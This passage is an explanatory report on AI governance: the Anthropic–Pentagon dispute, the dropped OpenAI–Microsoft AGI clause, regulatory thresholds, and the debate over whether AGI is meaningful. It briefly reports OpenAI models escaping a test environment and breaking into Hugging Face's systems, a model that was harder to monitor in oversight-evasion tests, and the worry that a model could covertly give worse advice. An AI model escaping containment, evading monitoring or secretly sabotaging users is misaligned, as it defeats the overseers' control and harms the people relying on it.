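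International law offers little more. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed one since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding rule. In the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for further talks and three voted against. But the assembly can't bind countries to a treaty they haven't joined, and the European Union's AI Act excludes defence.

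### Who should set the limits

The best argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows its model's weaknesses. A company that finds its product unfit for some purpose should be able to refuse to sell it for that purpose. The buyer can go to another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. This argument is much stronger for the limit on weapons than for the one on surveillance, because Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails but has no special authority on what privacy Americans are entitled to.

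Contracts are also a weak way to protect the public, because they bind only the parties that sign them. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Americans lost whatever protection Anthropic's limits gave them as the Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers.

The executive's claim to decide rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not the head of a software company. Commanders also need to know in advance that their tools will work. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander with minutes to stop an attack can't wait for a supplier to decide. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in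 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

The government's deeper worry is influence it can't see. It told the California court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model to reflect the company's own moral judgements. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a set of principles, and nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model that quietly gave worse advice about operations its developer disliked would be much more dangerous than an openly stated contract term, which the Pentagon can at least plan around. Tests might miss this behaviour if it appeared only in rare situations.

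The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating Anthropic differently. Every developer of a large AI model shapes its behaviour through training, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The contract term that Hegseth demanded wouldn't have helped either, since a company can sign such a term and still alter its model. The sensible response is to test every supplier's models more rigorously and avoid depending on any one supplier.

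Accountability also works less well for surveillance than for war. The executive would be deciding how closely to watch the people who are supposed to hold it to account, and much of that surveillance would be secret.

Courts can make the government prove what it says. The government had justified the ban partly with Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in mid-operation, but its lawyers stopped defending that claim once they had to produce evidence. But judges can enforce only the limits that the Constitution and Congress provide, and they are reluctant to manage military decisions during a war. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, partly because it didn't want to manage "how, and through whom" the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States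 Department of War*. Courts are also slow, and the Pentagon had had almost six months to replace Claude by the time Lin issued her final ruling.

Only Congress can set limits that apply to every supplier and every agency, and that outlast a change of president or company chief executive. It could require a warrant before agencies use AI to profile Americans. It could also turn the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law, and set the standard of reliability that Anthropic and the Pentagon never agreed on. Legislators act slowly and know less about AI than its developers do, so they should probably specify who must test a weapon and who may approve it, rather than write the technical standard themselves.

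Congress also has to write clear laws. The two courts reached opposite results partly because it had defined the same kind of risk in two ways. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind suggest a different reading. If the full court lets the ruling stand, legislators who disagree with it could amend the definition so that a supplier's openly stated limits don't count as manipulation.

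## AGI in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract, and the thresholds that laws use instead

For almost seven years, OpenAI's most important business relationship depended on what AGI meant, much as Anthropic's two court cases depended on what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used AGI as a trigger, a condition that brings a duty into force or ends one. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology. The Information reported in February 2026 that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI could also depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public.

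OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI trigger from their contract in April 2026, about four months before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The main laws on advanced AI instead use triggers such as computing power and revenue.

### What a declaration would have ended

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and didn't want to turn itself into a product company to get it, so it agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. AGI itself would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", according to a statement by OpenAI that VentureBeat quotes. (IP is intellectual property.)

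Under that wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models but lost any claim to the AGI. Willison describes the clause more broadly, as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The difference might not have mattered much, because few customers would have kept paying for the older models once OpenAI was selling something far better.

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, was to decide when the company had reached AGI. The companies' 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The board would therefore have had to judge whether a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work, but the definition includes no test for that.

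Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that which work counts as economically valuable depends partly on wages and regulation. If only licensed lawyers may draft wills, for example, drafting stays expensive and makes up more of the economy's value. A licensing rule could then affect whether a machine counted as AGI, even though permission is not part of the definition.

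Some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Futurism summarises. Microsoft accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019. OpenAI executives later reportedly discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent that could beat an advanced human programmer. That would have been hard to justify, since programming is a small part of all valuable work. But the decision was up to OpenAI's board, so Microsoft would have had to contest it in a long lawsuit in which a judge worked out what AGI was.

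### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Accounts differ on how this test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an additional requirement, so a system would have had to both outperform people and be able to make the required amount of money. Futurism describes it as a separate declaration of "sufficient AGI" that OpenAI could make.

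Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the test was based on profits a system *could* generate, so somebody would have had to forecast them. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

Profit is also a poor measure of ability. The desk system in the earlier example, which beats everyone at screen work, might earn very little if three competitors sold equally good systems at cost. A much weaker system could reach $100 billion in profit if it had a monopoly. Profit also depends on what the law allows, because a company can't earn legal fees from software that isn't allowed to practice law.

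The test makes more sense as a commercial term. It protected the early investors until OpenAI had "AGI", which roughly meant technology that could earn enough to pay them everything they were owed. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on its investments of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That target wasn't the contractual test, but it shows the scale of return Microsoft had in mind.

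### A panel, then fixed dates

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. From then on, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. On 27 April 2026 they amended the terms again. The table compares the terms as OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced them:

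| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft's rights stay exclusive until AGI | Ends immediately |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

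The October agreement had already made AGI much less important to the contract. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models whatever the panel found, so the finding would mainly affect exclusivity, research secrets and the payments.

The panel also addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of a claim that could save it money. But it didn't make the claim easier to judge. The companies didn't say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear on a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. OpenAI also kept control of the timing, because the panel would verify a declaration only after OpenAI had made it.

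The October agreement also gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies' engineers could apply. The companies didn't publish the limits, but said they were well above what developers were then using to train leading models.

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved hadn't changed. Two months later, the companies removed the AGI trigger. According to the April announcement, which doesn't mention AGI, OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause was gone, but the announcement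 only summarized the contract, so some doubt remained until OpenAI's president confirmed the removal in September.

### Why both companies wanted certainty

Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 10% of it (both figures are made up). Under the October terms, for each year earlier that the panel reached its verdict, OpenAI would have kept $5 billion that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft. Both companies would have had to plan around a few experts' opinion on a question that researchers disagree about.

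Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Since April 2026, Microsoft has had a licence with an end date and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. In return, it gave up exclusivity.

OpenAI got a limit on what it owes and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. Building a business with Amazon and other partners would have been hard while important terms depended on an event whose timing nobody could predict. In its announcement, OpenAI described the benefits as "flexibility, certainty" and greater predictability.

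The companies also gave up a safeguard for the public. The 2019 clause was meant to keep AGI out of ordinary commercial control so that a nonprofit board could decide what to do with it. If OpenAI builds a system in 2029 that can do everyone's job, Microsoft will have a licence to it. The public had no say in the contract, just as it had none in Anthropic's limits on military use.

### The "AGI era" begins after the trigger has gone

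OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler 2026).

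The definition had also changed. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is a different test from outperforming them at most valuable work. Brockman also said that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he once predicted, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). A gradual arrival is quite plausible, but a contract that depends on AGI needs a date on which it arrived.

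Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, Information Age reports. On 7 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and profits from enthusiasm about AI, so Huang was not a neutral judge.

None of these statements is known to have triggered a legal duty. Before October 2025, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from the new model, and under the October terms it would have gone to the panel for a decision. By September 2026, a declaration could have neither effect. Nothing in the EU, California and New York laws on advanced AI depends on whether AGI has been reached.

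OpenAI's charter has long promised that if another safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. But Brockman was talking about OpenAI's own model, so the promise didn't apply.

Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had no reason not to use it. Announcing AGI is easier now that Microsoft's rights no longer depend on it. Brockman's remark is therefore weak evidence that Astra is AGI, though this doesn't show that the model would fail a serious test.

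### Training compute

The laws that apply to models like Astra mostly regulate developers. They set out which companies must test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents. Other rules, such as Utah's and Illinois's, cover whether AI may renew a prescription or provide therapy.

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls under them if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This is almost as hard to judge as AGI, so under Article 51 a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it.

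The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes that threshold, or after learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model that used less compute. The threshold therefore mainly determines which developers the Commission looks at first.

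California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes operations used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

Anyone who knows what hardware a company used can estimate the compute:

*C = N × r × t*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of chips, *r* is how many useful operations each chip performs in a second, and *t* is the number of seconds. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Assume that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, which is a reasonable round number and not one that OpenAI has published. Together they would perform 10<sup>20</sup> a second, pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours and pass California's in less than 12 days.

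The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that a company can calculate it while still planning a model, before anyone knows what the model can do. The company's accountants and cloud provider will also have records of the hardware.

The main disadvantage is that compute measures what goes into a model rather than what it can do. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. It would then be below both thresholds but just as dangerous. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but the law would then also cover more and more harmless models.

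A developer can also save training compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, or by having a model do more computation when somebody uses it. New York's legislature tried to address distillation in the bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

### Revenue

That bill would have applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute. Before the bill became law, New York agreed to replace the spending test with one based on revenue. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

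SB 53 combines the same $500 million revenue threshold with its compute threshold. Every developer of a frontier model must publish certain information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only "large" developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

Revenue is easy to check, and California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a company can't escape the rule by moving its best model into a subsidiary with no customers. The threshold's main purpose is to spare small companies the cost of compliance.

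But revenue has little to do with danger. A new laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, trained one of the world's most capable models and sold nothing would owe the duties that California applies to every frontier developer. It wouldn't need a safety framework, though a large company with a much weaker model might. Revenue also lags, because SB 53 uses the figure for the previous calendar year, and an AI company can grow enormously in twelve months.

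### Dangerous capabilities

A more direct approach is to ask whether a model can do particular dangerous things, as OpenAI does in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the framework's High threshold in a category such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

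A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. People could still argue about what counts as "many" or "well-defended", but these tests are far more specific than "smarter than humans".

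On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra had reached it, which made Astra the first model to receive the rating. OpenAI delayed the release to add safeguards. It first gave Astra to selected organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to give paying customers a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

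In the same week, OpenAI's president announced AGI, which had no known legal effect, and the company announced a cybersecurity rating, which affected when customers could use the model and what they could do with it.

The rating has the same weakness as the 2019 AGI clause, because OpenAI is the judge. It wrote the thresholds and runs the tests. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protection.

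Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI too early. But it has a reason to avoid a Critical rating, which delays a product and restricts what the company can sell, even if the rating also advertises how powerful the model is. Outsiders can therefore probably believe OpenAI when it declares a model Critical, but they have less reason to trust it when it declares a model safe.

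The tests are also getting less informative. Forlini reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test on which OpenAI's previous best model scored 78.5%. A perfect score shows that a model is very good, but not how much harder a test it could pass. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Fried.

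SB 53 gives such company policies some legal force. It requires large developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, publish them in a framework, and follow that framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control.

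If OpenAI ignored its framework, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Still, the state can hold OpenAI to the thresholds the company has published without devising any itself.

### Government access before release

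The US government has taken another approach and asks for early access to the most advanced models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

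The government then applied considerable pressure outside that framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

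OpenAI submitted Astra for review before the September release. According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that the government had asked for no changes, and he called the process "a very good partnership". Outsiders can't judge how demanding the review was, because its terms aren't public. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

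Officials who examine each model can act before anyone is harmed, even on dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. But they can also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. In June the government was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Without a published threshold, it is hard to tell whether the Commerce Department was reacting to Anthropic's models or to the government's dispute with the company.

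### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Can an outsider measure it? | Can a firm game it? | Does it follow the risk? | When does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, under the 2019 contract | No | Yes, because OpenAI's board decided | Barely, since the definition is about economic value | When the board declares it |
| Training compute | Roughly, from the hardware and training time | To some extent, for instance by distillation | Loosely, and less as methods improve | As early as the planning of a model |
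| Developer's revenue | Yes, from its accounts | With difficulty | No, it follows the size of the business | In California, the year after revenue passes the threshold |
| Dangerous capabilities | Only with access to the model | Yes, if the firm runs its own tests | More closely than the others | During development or before release |
| US government access | No, because the terms are secret | Unclear | Only if officials judge it well | Up to 30 days before release |

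A model can do harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A review 30 days before release could easily come too late to prevent an incident like this.

The EU and California laws don't deal with such an incident very well either. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Constantin points out that the Commission's powers to evaluate a model also begin only once it is on the market. California's SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count separately. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic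 risks from using their models internally.

Compute and revenue thresholds work best for deciding which developers to examine. They can't show whether a model is dangerous, so the model has to be tested, preferably by someone other than the company selling it. The US government can currently examine a model before release, but does so under secret terms. The European Commission follows published rules, but usually can't examine a model until it is for sale.

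## Is AGI a meaningful threshold? Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and the replies

OpenAI's president announced "the AGI era" in September 2026, and nobody has pointed to a legal duty that changed as a result. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar prediction in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They argued that a declaration of AGI would not be "an actionable event", whatever definition the company used, and that businesses, safety researchers and policymakers would have no reason to act differently the next day.

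Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor often dispute different points. One dispute is whether anyone could tell that AGI had arrived. Another is whether its effects would jump at that point or build up over decades. Forecasters also disagree about whether to assume AGI at all. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, economists usually recognise a recession only months after it began, but it still puts people out of work.

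### The comparison with the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI companies treat AGI as the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb. A single goal made sense for the bomb because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and it immediately helped end the Second World War and changed the balance of power between countries. By contrast, they think that no particular level of ability separates AGI from what came before, that reaching any such level would have no immediate impact, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain.

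Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use tools as part of its reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw little improvement on earlier models. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a far more competent model of the same design. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download and run a chess engine, and it might meet several definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it, and they expect it would fail badly at many real-world tasks.

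Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI knowledge spreads too quickly for one country to dominate all the others by building AGI first, as it might if AGI were like the nuclear bomb. Hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI in private companies. Narayanan and Kapoor put Chinese developers at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025. If a technology takes decades to change an economy, a lead of a few months matters little, and countries gain more from using AI well than from inventing it first. But they state in a footnote that their essay doesn't analyse military AI. That is a large omission in a comparison with a weapon, because a few months' lead could matter most in war.

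### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that confusion about AGI arises because people care about its expected effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and the two are only loosely connected. They sort existing definitions into three kinds and find a flaw in each.

Some definitions of AGI refer to impact. The one in OpenAI's charter, for example, requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "category error" to test for this in a laboratory, because impact depends on the world as well as the machine. They give the example of a medical researcher, whose job includes running large experiments on people. They argue that society shouldn't and won't let an AI do that by itself, so an AI can't do the whole job, however capable it is.

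*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) had already proposed avoiding this problem by defining AGI in terms of a system's potential rather than its deployment. An AI that could replace workers would then count as AGI even if legal or ethical objections kept anyone from using it.

This is a good answer to the medical example. A human researcher also needs approval to experiment on patients, and nobody would call the researcher less able while the application is pending. The example shows that the job takes permission as well as capability. But Narayanan and Kapoor's further point is harder to answer. They argue that nobody will know whether AI *could* do the work until people use it everywhere, because no simulation is realistic enough. How serious this problem is depends on the job. Testers can check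 how well a machine drafts wills by giving it the facts of a thousand old cases and comparing its wills with the lawyers', but they can't find out how well it would run a five-year drug trial without letting it run one.

Other definitions depend on a machine's internal workings, such as whether it reasons as people do or understands causes. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers rely on substitutes like the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers have repeatedly built machines that pass such tests without the humanlike qualities the tests were supposed to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI could transform the economy while still lacking a toddler's understanding of some things, so they set these definitions aside.

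The most common definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, usually scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about human-machine parity that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers work towards these tests, though, and can end up with a system that passes them but isn't much use.

### Attempts to measure AGI

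Researchers have tried to design behavioural tests that are broader and harder to game. Morris and colleagues rate a system by how well it performs across most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The comparison is only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that drafts wills is compared with people who can draft them, not with the average adult. In September 2023 the team rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging", one level below Competent. But they wrote that a clear classification would need a standard set of tasks, which they didn't supply.

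Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, produced an actual score. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they borrow their tests from the psychology of human intelligence. Ten areas count for 10% each:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
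| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score depends on how much weight each area gets. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine areas split the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for every area.

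This definition can at least be used to decide whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI by how well they settle disputes, rates it highly for specifying exactly whom a machine has to match. The 2025 systems didn't meet the definition because it requires parity in every area.

Hendrycks and colleagues made AGI easier to observe, but in effect they did so by giving up the claim that makes it important, that AGI would change society. They write that their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic diffusion, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task better and more cheaply than people. Morris and colleagues kept the claim, writing that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change", but left the question of how to measure AGI for later. *Characterizing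 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the claim, which is that a general technology must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions before it changes society.

In a newer Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) are also more cautious about effects. They propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, on ten faculties that range from attention to social cognition. They found that several of these, including learning, lacked good tests. They also say that such tests can't replace trials of a system in its intended setting.

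The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. It notes that neither OpenAI's president nor Nvidia's chief executive had named a definition or a test, and it compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing. Astra's published scores ranged from 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on a benchmark called AutomationBench. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests. The society concludes that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

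Even on a single test, a system's score can depend heavily on the software around it. In ARC-AGI-3, a system must work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% when the software carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep, and 99.9% when it also preserved Astra's reasoning from one step to the next. At a low reasoning-effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the software, but admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

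ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI. Pioneers of the field also have different intuitions about AGI, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less training text and computing power than today's models.

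Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem to be right that people won't simply know AGI when they see it. They overstate the point if they mean that AGI can't be observed under any definition. Anyone can choose a definition, publish the tests and check whether a system passes, but the result will show only what those tests measure.

### Why effects might not jump

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about AI's effects rests on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. They set it out at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

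Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps between a better model and a richer economy. Researchers improve the model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. The last step is the slowest. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in the renamed newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan gives the example of factories that replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The gains came when owners realised that electricity could deliver power anywhere in the building and reorganised the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and meant new ways of training and hiring workers, as well as new labour laws.

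Unreliable AI slows the process further. Narayanan points out that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A law firm could use the first agent for the wills it always gets right, but would have to check everything the second one drafted. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

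Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about danger relies on the difference between capability and power. Capability is the capacity to solve a given task correctly, and is a property of the system. Power is the ability to change the environment, and depends on what people let the system do. Their example is Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI", which begins with capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing good novels, then moves on to powers such as ordering materials and directing experiments. A model might be able to design an experiment by itself, but somebody has to give it a laboratory and a budget. So they reject the idea that AI development has a critical point at which people can no longer stay in control.

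Power in this sense is close to what law and contracts permit, but the more capable a system is, the less its power depends on what people meant to give it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had no permission to be there, but they were capable enough to find a way in. Careful engineering can make such escapes rarer, and people still decide how much to connect a model to.

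### Why the last tasks matter

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse for good only when machines can do every task, so the step from 99% to 100% matters more than any before it. The same reasoning applies to the speed of research. A formula from computer engineering called Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

*S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]*

where *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

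| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 100 times | No limit |

Kapoor and Narayanan cite this law to explain why fast AI might barely speed up research. The upper rows support them, because a project that is half human work can never go more than twice as fast. But if bottlenecks hold progress back, removing the last one has an enormous effect, as the lower rows show, and this supports their opponents.

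The formula applies no matter why part of the work stays slow. For example, if the law required a person to approve every experiment, and approvals took 1% of the time research takes now, no AI could make research more than 100 times faster.

### The argument from automated AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors apply this reasoning to AI research in AI 2027, a scenario they published in April 2025. In the scenario, once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it develops better AI, which does the research faster, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. According to the course notes *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self Improvement*, the scenario has AI assistants speeding up improvements in algorithms by 50% in early 2026. By January 2027, a model matches the best human experts at research engineering but is only as good as a mediocre scientist at judging which ideas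 to pursue.

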